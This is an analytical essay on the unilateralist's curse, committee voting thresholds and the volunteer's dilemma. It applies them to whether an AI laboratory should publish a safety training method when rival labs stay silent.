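# When unilateralist reasoning favors action over restraint in AI development

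## The unilateralist's curse and the case for deferring to others

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often when any one of them can act alone and each relies only on its own fallible estimate of a step's value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg set out the standard version of the idea, a small probability model, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), and drew a rule of restraint from the model. People who worry about advanced AI mostly cite the paper for that rule, as a reason not to release a tool or publish a finding when others have held back.

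Suppose an AI laboratory has found a training method that makes a language model much more likely to report its own mistakes. Four rival laboratories with comparable staff and computers work on the same problems, and none has published anything like it. Publishing the method would let every developer build safer systems, but it might also help them build more capable ones sooner, since a model that notices its errors does better work. After debating it, the laboratory's researchers lean slightly towards publishing. Should the rivals' silence change their minds?

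Choices of this sort are common. *On Closed-Door AI Safety Research*, a 2025 essay that draws on conversations with current and former staff of the large developers, describes laboratories that keep part of their safety work internal and decide case by case what to release. The essay also cites the precedent of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method began as a safety technique, but it then made chatbots profitable and so funded more work on capabilities. People still dispute whether publishing it did more good than harm.

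### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N actors who all want the common good and who can each take the same step whatever the others want. They call this a unilateralist situation. The step has a true value V, positive or negative, which does not depend on who takes it. The actors can't observe V directly, so each estimates it, with an error that is centred on zero and independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is positive.

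Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. An actor then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that somebody acts is what remains:

1 − F(−V)^N

When V is negative, this is the probability of an error of commission, that is, of a step that turns out to be harmful.

The paper's illustrations use normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so V is measured against the size of a typical misjudgment. If a step has V = −1, a single actor mistakes it for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 29% with two actors, 40% with three, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. It approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the step look good.

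The curse arises even when every actor is an altruist and their estimates are as often too low as too high, because the group acts on its highest estimate. The average of five independent estimates will usually lie close to the truth, which is why juries and votes can work well, but the highest of the five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the truth. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few of them could do little harm.

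Mistakes in the other direction are much rarer, because the group misses a good step only if every actor underrates it. With five actors and V = +1, all five hold back in about one in ten thousand cases. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain this asymmetry in a footnote and give it as their reason for focusing on harmful steps.

Real people resemble the model's actors. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments, some with elected policymakers and doctors, on situations where everyone shares a goal but holds different information. Participants often imposed a risky event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. People also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more reluctant to act. This reluctance reduced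 excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, but in most conditions the group still acted too often.

In a reply to the original article, Armstrong (2016) says the curse deserves most attention when it involves small risks of extreme harm, fields with little regulation, or new technologies. Frontier AI arguably fits all three, which helps explain why the argument caught on in that field.

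### Correcting for being the one who decides

Economists already knew of a similar problem, the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as the right to drill for oil, the bidder with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. The two problems have the same structure, except that bidders are after their own gain. A careful bidder allows for the curse by estimating what the object is worth if their bid turns out to be the highest, and offers less.

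The same correction applies here. If another laboratory is going to publish anyway, our laboratory's decision changes nothing. Its decision matters only when everyone else holds back, so it should estimate the value of publishing assuming that everyone else has held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires. They assume that the true values of such actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each actor acts only if its estimate exceeds the same threshold T. The best T is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

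For example, a laboratory with an estimate of 0.9 and no rivals should publish, since on these assumptions publishing is worth 0.45 on average. If it has three equally able rivals deciding independently by the same rule, it should not publish. The researchers who leaned only slightly towards publishing should hold back with just one rival.

The higher threshold makes a harmful step much less likely to go ahead and a beneficial one only slightly less likely. When four actors all use a threshold of 1, the step with V = −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a step with V = +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

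*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay in game theory, derives a stable solution in which each actor acts on a favourable impression only some of the time. If everyone followed their own impression, no individual would have good reason to do so, because being the only one to act would mean that all the others had unfavourable impressions. But if everyone held back regardless of their impression, the others' inaction would reveal nothing, and an individual's own impression would count again. With 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each should act on a favourable one in about 15% of cases.

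That helps less than the essay's title might suggest. On those figures, the group still publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive actors, and it now fails to publish a beneficial paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same 15 would err in fewer than 2% of cases. This supports the essay's conclusion that careful private reasoning is a poor substitute for talking to one another.

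People also may not reason this way unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* gives the average bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. In a setting prone to the winner's curse, buyers bid 3.78 on average, when the fully rational bid was about 3.00. In a mirror-image setting, they bid 0.74, when the rational bid was about 1.00. Neglecting what their own success would imply can make people too timid as well as too bold.

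### Three remedies and a principle

Bostrom and colleagues offer three ways to avoid the curse. Actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, in the hope of resolving their disagreement. Each can correct their estimate for the chance that they are the outlier, as a careful bidder does in an auction. Or they can defer to the group in what they do while keeping their own opinion of the step, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought."

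Sharing is the best option where it is possible, partly because it catches plain mistakes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten groups that each judge a tricky case correctly 90% of the time. If the action they are considering is harmful, all ten judge it correctly only about 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside cut each group's error rate from 10% to 3%, that figure would rise to 74%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a modest gain in accuracy helps when one group's error is enough for the harmful action to go ahead.

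AI laboratories have few channels for comparing judgments. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies want to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They might use it to compare judgments on publication. Even then, disclosure is sometimes the step in dispute, as the 2016 article points out, and the laboratory in our example cannot ask its rivals about the method without revealing much of it.

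All three remedies are ways to follow the principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor in a unilateralist situation who is motivated by the common good should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" applies the principle to blocking a step as well as to taking one. It makes only a prima facie case for the principle and acknowledges that history doesn't clearly support it.

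The words "just enough" matter because the paper's stated aim is to remove any "surfeit or deficit" of steps. A rule that prevented every harmful step by preventing most good ones would not meet that aim.

### Strict deference and majority rule

The 2016 article discusses norms milder than strict deference, the rule that an actor should not act unless every other able actor agrees. People often reduce the principle to that rule in conversation, but the article does not recommend it. Under one of the milder norms, actors follow existing laws and customs where doing so would lift the curse. Under another, they promote a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result. When no vote is possible, an actor can estimate how one would probably go and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

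The difference is large. The figures below apply the model to five actors, each voting or acting on its own estimate, which has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1.

| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor is enough | 58% | 99.99% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
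| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Strict deference nearly eliminates errors of commission, but it creates errors of omission, failures to take a step that would have been good, at the same 58% rate at which unrestrained action produced harmful errors. The outcome now depends on the most pessimistic estimate instead of the most optimistic one. With a majority vote, it depends on the middle estimate.

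So if our laboratory could poll all five, it might have good reason to publish even if two rivals were opposed, though strict deference would require it to stop at the first objection.

Majority rule also makes it necessary to decide who votes, which is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some actors may be unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. If only actors able to take the step can vote, a laboratory that thought a line of research too dangerous to pursue has no result to publish and therefore no vote, and the remaining voters will lean towards publication. Extending the vote to everyone the step affects would correct for that, but it would include people who cannot be told what they are voting on.

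### What the model assumes

The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 depend on a prior expected value of zero, the assumption that steps of this kind do as much harm as good on average. That assumption is convenient for a diagram, but the right threshold is lower if published safety methods have mostly done good, and higher if they have mostly sped up dangerous work.

In the model, acting also places no burden on the actor. The laboratory in our example, however, would have to spend weeks of its researchers' time writing up the method, and it might give competitors a commercial advantage. An actor who bears such burdens alone may not act even when it thinks acting would be very good for the world.

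Every actor in the model has also assessed the step, so an actor who does nothing must have judged it harmful. The four silent rivals may have made that judgment, but they may equally have never found the method, or found it and had no time to write it up.

In the version of the model that produces the familiar numbers, any actor can take the step and none can stop it, although "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" notes that a power to block creates the same problem in reverse. Finally, V is the same in the model whether the laboratory publishes today or in two years, even though developers may by then have deployed the systems that the method would have made safer.

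Other simplifications matter less here, but the direction of their effects is known. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will make similar mistakes, and five actors with similar errors behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which weakens the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say in the working paper that the curse might even offset the bias of actors who lean towards pessimism, though they expect such cases to be rare.

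The 2016 article says little about steps that really are good. It states that there is "no problem for positive initiatives" because somebody will very probably take them even if one or two actors are overly cautious. That is correct within the model, but the model assumes that actors have examined the step, need no resources to take it, cannot be blocked, lose nothing by waiting, and have not yet learned to defer to one another. The remaining sections test whether the claim holds when those conditions fail.

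## When acting alone does better than waiting for consent

In the five-actor model, letting any actor proceed alone allows bad steps at the same rate that requiring everyone's consent blocks good ones. Because the error rates are equal, a group choosing between the two rules also needs to know how many of the steps it faces are good and how much damage the bad ones do.

Sah and Stiglitz made this comparison decades before the curse had a name, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), which examines why market economies and centrally run ones make different mistakes. In a market, an idea that one firm rejects may still be taken up by another, whether the idea is good or bad. Where every level of an organisation must approve, a single rejection is final. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members tell one another only whether they approve of a project, not why. That assumption fits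 the laboratory with the error-reporting method, because the laboratory has reason to keep its evidence to itself.

### What a split verdict is worth

Suppose two assessors are considering a set of possible steps. A share g of the steps are good and bring a benefit b, while the rest do harm c. Each assessor judges a good step good with probability t, and mistakes a bad step for a good one with a smaller probability f.

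If one approval suffices, a good step goes ahead unless both reject it, which has probability 1 − (1 − t)². If both must approve, it goes ahead with probability t². The gap between these is 2t(1 − t), and for bad steps it is 2f(1 − f). Weighting the gaps by what good and bad steps are worth shows that "one suffices" has the higher expected value when

g·b·t(1 − t) > (1 − g)·c·f(1 − f)

The two rules give different results only when the assessors disagree, which happens with probability 2t(1 − t) for a good step. The condition therefore holds when steps that divide the assessors do more good than harm on average. In that case, adding a second assessor who can only block steps makes the expected outcome worse.

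With N assessors the two rules still differ only when the verdict is split, and the condition becomes

g·b·[1 − t^N − (1 − t)^N] > (1 − g)·c·[1 − f^N − (1 − f)^N]

The left bracket is the probability that the assessors fail to agree when the step is good, and the right bracket is the same probability when the step is bad.

If assessors are as likely to recognise a good step as a bad one, so that t = 1 − f, the brackets are equal and cancel. The condition becomes g·b > (1 − g)·c, which means that the prior expected value is positive, regardless of the assessors' skill. Because good and bad steps divide opinion equally often, disagreement is no evidence of which kind of step this is, so the group should judge it by what such steps are usually worth.

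This changes when assessors' errors lean one way. Suppose each assessor approves only half of the good steps but just 5% of the bad ones. Five such people disagree about 94% of good steps and 23% of bad ones, so disagreement is evidence that a step is good. "One suffices" then beats unanimity unless expected harm, (1 − g)·c, exceeds about four times expected benefit, g·b. If assessors are permissive, approving 95% of good steps and half of the bad ones, "one suffices" does better only when expected benefit exceeds about four times expected harm. For example, if three-quarters of steps are good and b = c = 1, the prior expected value is comfortably positive, yet five permissive assessors gain an average of 0.57 per step under unanimity and only 0.51 under "one suffices".

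Fear of blame is one reason to expect real assessors to be cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models reviewers who lose esteem if they voted for an innovation that turned out badly, and gives drug-approval panels as an example. A safety team that would answer for a harmful release, but not for a useful tool it kept back, is in much the same position. But the people who decide on a release often built the system themselves, and enthusiasm for their own invention pushes them toward releasing it.

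### Five assessors

The table applies the rules to five independent assessors, each of whom judges both good and bad steps correctly 80% of the time (t = 0.8, f = 0.2). The benefit of a good step is always 1, and each entry is the expected value per step considered.

| Approvals needed | Usually good, modest harm (g = 0.9, c = 1) | Usually good, rare large harm (g = 0.9, c = 20) | Even odds, large harm (g = 0.5, c = 10) |
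|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.83 | −0.44 | −2.86 |
| Two | 0.87 | 0.37 | −0.82 |
| Three (a majority) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Four | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| All five | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Perfect judgment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the top left entry, for example, a good step has at least one supporter 99.97% of the time and a bad step has one 67% of the time, so the value is 0.9 × 0.9997 − 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.83.

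When steps are usually good and the harm is modest, strict deference, which means waiting until five competent assessors all agree, loses most of the possible benefit. It captures 0.29 of a possible 0.90, because all five agree that a good step is good only a third of the time. Taking every step without assessment would yield 0.80.

The middle column keeps the share of good steps at 90% and changes only the size of the harm. The larger harm makes "one suffices" worse than never acting, because two-thirds of the bad steps still get through. Unanimity does better than "one suffices" once c exceeds 9, the point where the prior expected value is zero. So the fact that most releases turn out fine is a poor argument for acting alone without an estimate of how bad the others might be.

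When the possible harm is large, there is again good reason for caution, but little reason to require unanimity. Majority rule does better than either acting alone or requiring unanimity in every column, and where harm is rare but large, it yields two and a half times as much value as requiring unanimity.

A simple majority isn't always the best number of approvals, though. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) derive the best number for a committee of any size in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. With the accuracy assumed here, each approval multiplies the odds that a step is good by four, and each rejection divides them by four. The group should act when the resulting odds, multiplied by the benefit, exceed the harm. It should therefore require two approvals when steps are usually good and harm is modest, three when large harm is rare, and four when the odds are even. In none of the columns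 should it act on a single approval against four considered rejections. Even where 90% of steps are good, a step with exactly one supporter among five is good only 12% of the time. "One suffices" still beats unanimity there because most of the good steps that only unanimity would block have three or four supporters.

### How far to trust the majority

A majority vote needs all five people to assess the step and report their views. Under "one suffices", people can assess the step in turn and stop at the first approval, which takes 1.5 assessments on average in the left-hand column. The majority's advantage in that column is about 0.01, so it disappears if each assessment reduces the benefit by more than 0.3%. In the other two columns, the majority's lead is far too large for such reductions to matter.

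The table also assumes that assessors judge well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers a rough check, using experienced researchers' comparisons of pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that researchers agree with one another on 77% of the 92 test pairs, while an AI model, Fable 5, matched their preferences on 60%. Researchers can agree and still be wrong, and the study kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence, so an accuracy of 80% may be too high for a laboratory judging a contested release.

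If assessors are right only 60% of the time, majority rule no longer does best. For usually good steps with modest harm, it is worth 0.58, while "one suffices" is worth 0.80. Where large harm is rare, unanimity does slightly better, at 0.05 against −0.02. At even odds, every rule loses value, so the group should leave such steps alone. These results fit Sah and Stiglitz's general 1988 finding that, when the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a majority as individual judgment improves. Poor assessors add little to what the group already knew, so the group should rely more on that prior knowledge.

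Shared mistakes do similar damage. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, solutions, programs and answers were correct. The errors of openly available models from different developers had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the paper's scale. By the paper's formula, if assessors with that correlation were each right 80% of the time, their majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many voted. At even odds with large harm, the majority's gain of 0.18 becomes a loss of about 0.26. Human assessors at rival laboratories may be more independent than these models, but a laboratory that gives its reviews to several AI systems should not count them as several independent opinions.

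In this experiment, choosing the threshold to fit the potential losses helped more than modelling the correlation between errors. It cut the average loss from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50, and modelling the correlation as well cut it to 50.77.

In venture capital, acting on a lone supporter's view is standard practice. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms and heard from 35. For the earliest investments, 60% let a single partner commit the firm whatever the others think, and another 30% allow it unless somebody vetoes the deal. Far fewer use either rule at the next stage, and most want a majority or a consensus for mature companies.

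*Catching outliers*, the later journal version by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that the firms' own reason is to catch outliers. A few start-ups earn most of the money, and these tend to be outstanding in one respect and flawed in others, so one partner may see the strength while the rest see the flaws. In the 2020 paper's example of five partners making 25 investments, the chance of finding at least one that returns ten times its cost is 56% if one partner's support is enough, 20% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity.

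The two-value model above can't capture this, because it treats all good steps as equally good. But the investors' argument carries over to AI only for steps with limited losses and potentially extreme gains. A fund can lose no more than it put in, while the damage from a dangerous release has no such limit and falls on other people. If the extreme outcomes are harms, and only one assessor can see the fatal flaw, then by the same reasoning one objection should be enough to stop the step.

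### Assessors adjust to the rule

So far t and f have stayed the same whatever the rule, but people vote differently when the rule changes. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke asked 140 business students in small teams to vote on nine start-ups. Students voted for an average of 2.86 start-ups when one yes vote would commit the team, and 3.89 when it took two. The paper opens with the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which lowered its threshold to a single vote in order to invest more, but found that its partners became much less inclined to vote yes.

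This makes acting alone less dangerous than the table suggests. Suppose the five assessors, knowing that any one of them can trigger the step, became strict enough to approve only half of the good steps and 5% of the bad ones. With rare large harm, "one suffices" would then be worth 0.42 instead of −0.44, still well below the 0.73 that a majority achieves at the original accuracy. At even odds with large harm, "one suffices" would still lose 0.65 per step.

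The basic result can even reverse when assessors fully adjust their cut-offs to the rule and the mix of projects, as they do in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984). With equal gains and losses, "one suffices" does better when fewer than half of the projects are good, and unanimity does better when more than half are. When most projects are bad, assessors who can act alone set a bar so high that no bad project clears it. When most are good, assessors under unanimity approve every project that could be good, so requiring everyone's consent blocks few good projects and catches some of the bad ones.

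The reversal depends on errors never exceeding a fixed size, since otherwise no cut-off is completely safe. But it shows that the drawbacks of strict deference depend on how hard consent is to get. Consent is easy to get from people who approve unless they have strong evidence of harm, but hard to get when each person must be convinced or when a group counts silence as opposition.

### A favourable prior in the original model

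The same lesson holds in the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, where value is a matter of degree. Suppose steps are worth m on average instead of zero, while the variances of true values and errors both stay at 1. A lone actor with an estimate x should then expect the step to be worth (x + m)/2, which is positive whenever x is above −m. If m = 1, the actor should go ahead even with an estimate of −0.8, because the step has an expected value of 0.1 and is still more likely to be good than bad.

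The effect is weaker when there are other actors. Repeating the paper's calculation with m = 1 lowers the best threshold from 0.54 to about −0.10 for two actors, and from 1 to about 0.56 for four. The laboratory with an estimate of 0.9 and three equally able rivals should now publish, although it should have held back on a neutral prior. A laboratory in the same position whose estimate only slightly favours publishing should still hold back.

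*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reaches a similar conclusion for actors who see only a favourable or an unfavourable sign. Each can act on its own favourable sign if there are few actors, the signs are not very reliable, and the benefit of a good publication is much greater than the harm of a bad one.

### Which class does the step belong to?

All of this depends on g, b and c, which Sah and Stiglitz assume the decision-makers know. That assumption may be tolerable for a mutual fund or a drug regulator. But an AI laboratory first has to decide which other steps its own step resembles, and philosophers have long known that this choice of reference class can determine the answer.

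A laboratory could accurately describe the method that makes a model report its own mistakes in two ways. If it calls the method a safety tool, it might look at other safety tools and conclude that 90% do good and the rest do modest harm. If it calls the method dual-use, meaning that it serves both safety and the building of more capable systems, it might conclude that such releases do good half of the time and ten times as much harm when they go wrong. With these invented figures, changing the label from safety tool to dual-use moves the method from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one and lowers the value of letting any one laboratory publish from 0.83 to −2.86.

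A laboratory unsure which description fits can average over them. On these figures, "one suffices" does better than unanimity only if the laboratory is at least 85% confident that the safety-tool figures are correct. The threshold is this high because treating a dangerous release as benign loses about 3.0 per step, while the opposite mistake loses about 0.5.

Li and Hai recommend estimating the odds from past cases that someone has adjudicated, but there are few such cases in published AI research. People still argue, for example, about the overall effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

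The record also includes only the steps that somebody chose to take. Sah and Stiglitz distinguish the projects an organisation considers from those it accepts, which are better on average because it has screened them. If half of all proposed releases are bad, and five assessors who are each right 80% of the time decide by majority vote, 94% of the approved releases will be good. A laboratory that took g = 0.94 from that record and dropped the vote would be removing the screening that made the record good.

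Rare harms may not appear in the record of past releases. If the harm from a bad release is 20 times the benefit of a good one, the "one suffices" rule does worse than unanimity once more than about 5% of releases are bad. At that threshold, thirty releases in a row would still be harmless 23% of the time. The 1984 paper speculates that, among projects in general, unprofitable ideas are common, profitable ones are scarce, and the worst losses exceed the best gains. Safety tools might well be an exception, but whoever wants to act alone has to show that they are.

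A lenient rule also changes what people propose. The 1984 paper models inventors who earn more when an organisation accepts their projects, so they consider its rule when choosing what to invent. If anyone may release a safety tool without consulting others, developers have a reason to describe borderline work as a safety tool, and the share of good releases under that label will fall. The venture capital firms partly avoid this problem because their lenient rule depends on how mature a company is, which a partner who likes the deal can't easily redescribe. A rule that lets developers release some AI tools without consultation would need criteria that are similarly hard to redescribe, such as whether the tool can run without access to a powerful model, or whether it improves performance on tasks unrelated to safety.

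If the group can vote, it does not need to settle the class precisely. Li and Hai suggest checking which rule remains best across the plausible range of odds and losses. For five assessors who are each right 80% of the time, requiring three approvals, a simple majority, is best whenever expected harm is between a quarter and four times the expected benefit. The two descriptions of the error-reporting method fall outside that range on opposite sides, but a majority vote still has positive value under both, at 0.84 and 0.18.

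## Why useful actions go undone, and what other actors' silence shows

Even if all five laboratories voted to publish the error-reporting method, one of them would still have to publish it. That laboratory would carry the whole burden, while the other four would get the method without contributing. Each might therefore favour publication but wait for another to go first, in which case nobody would publish.

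A published method is a public good because everybody can use it, whether or not they helped to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that contributions to such a good add up. A secret shared by five laboratories is only as safe as the least careful of them makes it, so secrecy is a "weakest-link" good. A safety method is closer to a "best-shot" good, where everyone gets the largest amount that any one contributor provides, so a second laboratory adds nothing by publishing the same method.

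Free riding means using a good while leaving others to provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected it to be worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link ones, and their experiments confirmed this. The unilateralist's curse has a similar structure, since one actor determines the outcome for everyone. But the curse comes from misjudging an action's value, whereas free riders can leave a useful action undone even when they judge its value correctly.

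### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled the problem as a simple game. N actors decide at the same time, without talking, whether to volunteer to provide a good. If at least one volunteers, every actor gets a benefit U, but each volunteer loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

An actor does best to volunteer if nobody else will, and to hold back if somebody else will. The actors would benefit from appointing one volunteer, but they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them. In the only equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, each volunteers with the same probability, and none would gain by changing its own strategy.

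Let q be the probability that an actor holds back. A volunteer gets U − K for certain. An actor who holds back gets U unless the other N − 1 all hold back too, which is worth U(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. Therefore

q^(N−1) = K/U

and the probability that all N hold back is

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

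If the burden of volunteering is a fifth of the good's value to each actor (K/U = 0.2), a lone actor always provides the good. Two actors fail to provide it 4% of the time, five 13% and twenty 18%. Adding actors raises the failure rate because each actor's chance of volunteering drops from 80% with two actors to 33% with five and 8% with twenty.

What a volunteer gives up, K, matters more than the number of actors. When K/U = 0.8, none of five actors volunteers 76% of the time. Once K exceeds U, nobody ever volunteers, even if the good is worth a thousand times K to the rest of the world. An actor who cares about the rest of the world has a larger U and so is more likely to volunteer. But it would still rather somebody else did, so altruists can also free ride on one another.

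Five actors almost never miss a good step with V = +1 in the model of the curse, but they miss a good step 13% of the time in Diekmann's game with K/U = 0.2, even though they make no errors of judgment in that game.

### Group size in experiments

Real people free ride less than the equilibrium predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each played the game once, knowing the size of their group. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table shows how many volunteered, with the equilibrium predictions in brackets.

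| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of €5 | Volunteered at a cost of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% (29%) | 20% (11%) |
| 15 | 20% (5%) | 11% (2%) |
| 39 | 23% (2%) | 23% (0.6%) |
| About 100 | 21% (0.7%) | 18% (0.2%) |

All sixteen groups of 15 or more found a volunteer, although the theory predicts that nearly half of the groups of 15 would have none at the lower cost, and nearly four-fifths at the higher. Luck played some part, since at a volunteering rate of 11% a group of 15 would still have no volunteer about 17% of the time. The smallest groups, those of three, did worst, with only 67% finding a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

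According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), other experiments also tend to confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. They explain this with a model in which people's decisions are partly random, so somebody in a large group is likely to volunteer on a whim.

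Campos-Mercade (2020) prefers a different explanation in *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*. In his experiment, with 80 people in Copenhagen, a "victim" began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Of lone bystanders, 61% chose to help at once, compared with 18% of those in pairs and 11% of those in groups of four. Yet the share of victims who got help at some point rose from 75% with one bystander to 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of bystanders never helped under any conditions, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

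This suggests that larger groups help most when few people are willing to act. A companion paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), works out when larger groups start to do worse. With K/U = 0.2, five actors fail 13% of the time as long as at least a third of the population is willing to act, so one actor alone does better only if more than 87% are willing. In 80 field studies of bystanders, that threshold was roughly 80%. In the paper's own experiment, people could pay €3 to give a stranger €5. Among those who paid when nobody else could, 60% also paid in groups of three if they knew that most others in their pool were unwilling, but only 40% did if they knew that most were willing. For the same reason, a community whose members trust one another to care about safety may leave more undone.

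The effect of team size on volunteering also depends on the purpose of the work. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on a German job platform to rate online comments for hate speech, then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch. If anyone accepted, the whole team earned a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a follow-up, the researchers told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these workers, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30.

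Safety researchers who believe in their work may behave like these raters, and if many people could build a tool, somebody probably will. But only a few laboratories can publish findings about the most powerful models, and the drawbacks of publishing may offset most of what they would gain. The closest match in these experiments is Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three at the higher cost, 59% of which ended up with nothing.

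### When acting pays

Other steps are so cheap or profitable that nobody needs to be persuaded to take them. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) gives the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. This would cost roughly eight billion dollars a year, so a single medium-sized economy could afford it and might do it to save its own harvests, regardless of the effect on rainfall elsewhere. Weitzman calls such an actor a "free driver". A free driver may act without misjudging anything, knowing that it gains while others lose. Weitzman thinks free driving may be easier to govern than free riding, because countries have to agree only on whether to act, not on who pays.

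So whether a group does too much or too little depends on the sign of the private payoff. The table below uses the five actors from the model of the curse, but whoever acts also receives a private gain or loss. This payoff leaves the total good unchanged, as when a commercial lead passes from one laboratory to another. Actors measure the payoff on the same scale as V, and act if their estimate of V plus the payoff is positive.

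| Private payoff from acting | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| None | 58% | 99.99% |
| Loss of 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Loss of 2 | 0.7% | 58% |
| Loss of 3 | 0.02% | 11% |

A loss of 1 has much the same effect as the principle of conformity, under which five actors should each require an estimate a little above 1 before acting. Actors who face such a loss and also correct for the unilateralist's curse will require an estimate of about 2, and will miss about 42% of good steps like this one. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where a group is already biased against acting alone, following their principle worsens that bias. Free riding would lower the figures in the bottom rows further, because the table assumes that nobody holds back in the hope that someone else will bear the loss.

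A laboratory may find it hard to tell whether publishing a paper is good or bad even for itself, because the researchers who wrote it gain a reputation while the company loses part of its lead.

The curse also has an opposite, the "unilateralist's gift", where one party's action leaves others better off. Open-source software is the usual example. Anyone can release a better program, and it is hard to make everybody's software worse because users can keep the version they have. There is still too little good software because it takes time to write. Users' freedom to choose prevents harm only when a bad release would hurt the users themselves. They will ignore a clumsy tool for testing models, but attackers will use a tool that helps them harm others.

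### Refusal and silence

The burden of acting also affects what an actor can learn from others' silence, meaning their observable inaction. They may have assessed the step and judged it harmful, which would make their silence an informed refusal. But they may also have found the step too burdensome, been unable to take it, or never assessed it. Assessing it takes effort too. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* treats gathering information as a form of volunteering, because one person's finding can serve everyone connected to them. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the search to others.

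Suppose that nine steps of a certain kind are good for every one that is bad. A bad step does as much harm as a good one does good, so a supporter should act as long as the odds that the step is good exceed 1. Each assessor is right 80% of the time, so each verdict shifts the odds by a factor of four, as in the committee calculations. The supporter's own approval raises the odds from 9 to 36. One informed refusal lowers them to 9, a second to 2.25 and a third to 0.56, so the supporter should not act after three refusals.

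Silence weighs less, because it would often have occurred anyway. Let s be the probability that an actor who judges the step good stays silent all the same. If the step is good, a given actor is silent with probability 0.2 + 0.8s, counting those who wrongly judge it harmful and those who approve but do nothing. If it is bad, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2s. Each silent actor therefore multiplies the odds by

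(0.2 + 0.8s) / (0.8 + 0.2s)

At s = 0.9 this is 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94, and four silent actors reduce the odds only from 36 to 28.

| Chance that an approving actor stays silent anyway (s) | Odds that the step is good after four silences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 90% | 28 |

In the top row, every silence is an informed refusal. If three refusals would stop a supporter, it would take 57 silent actors to do the same at s = 0.9.

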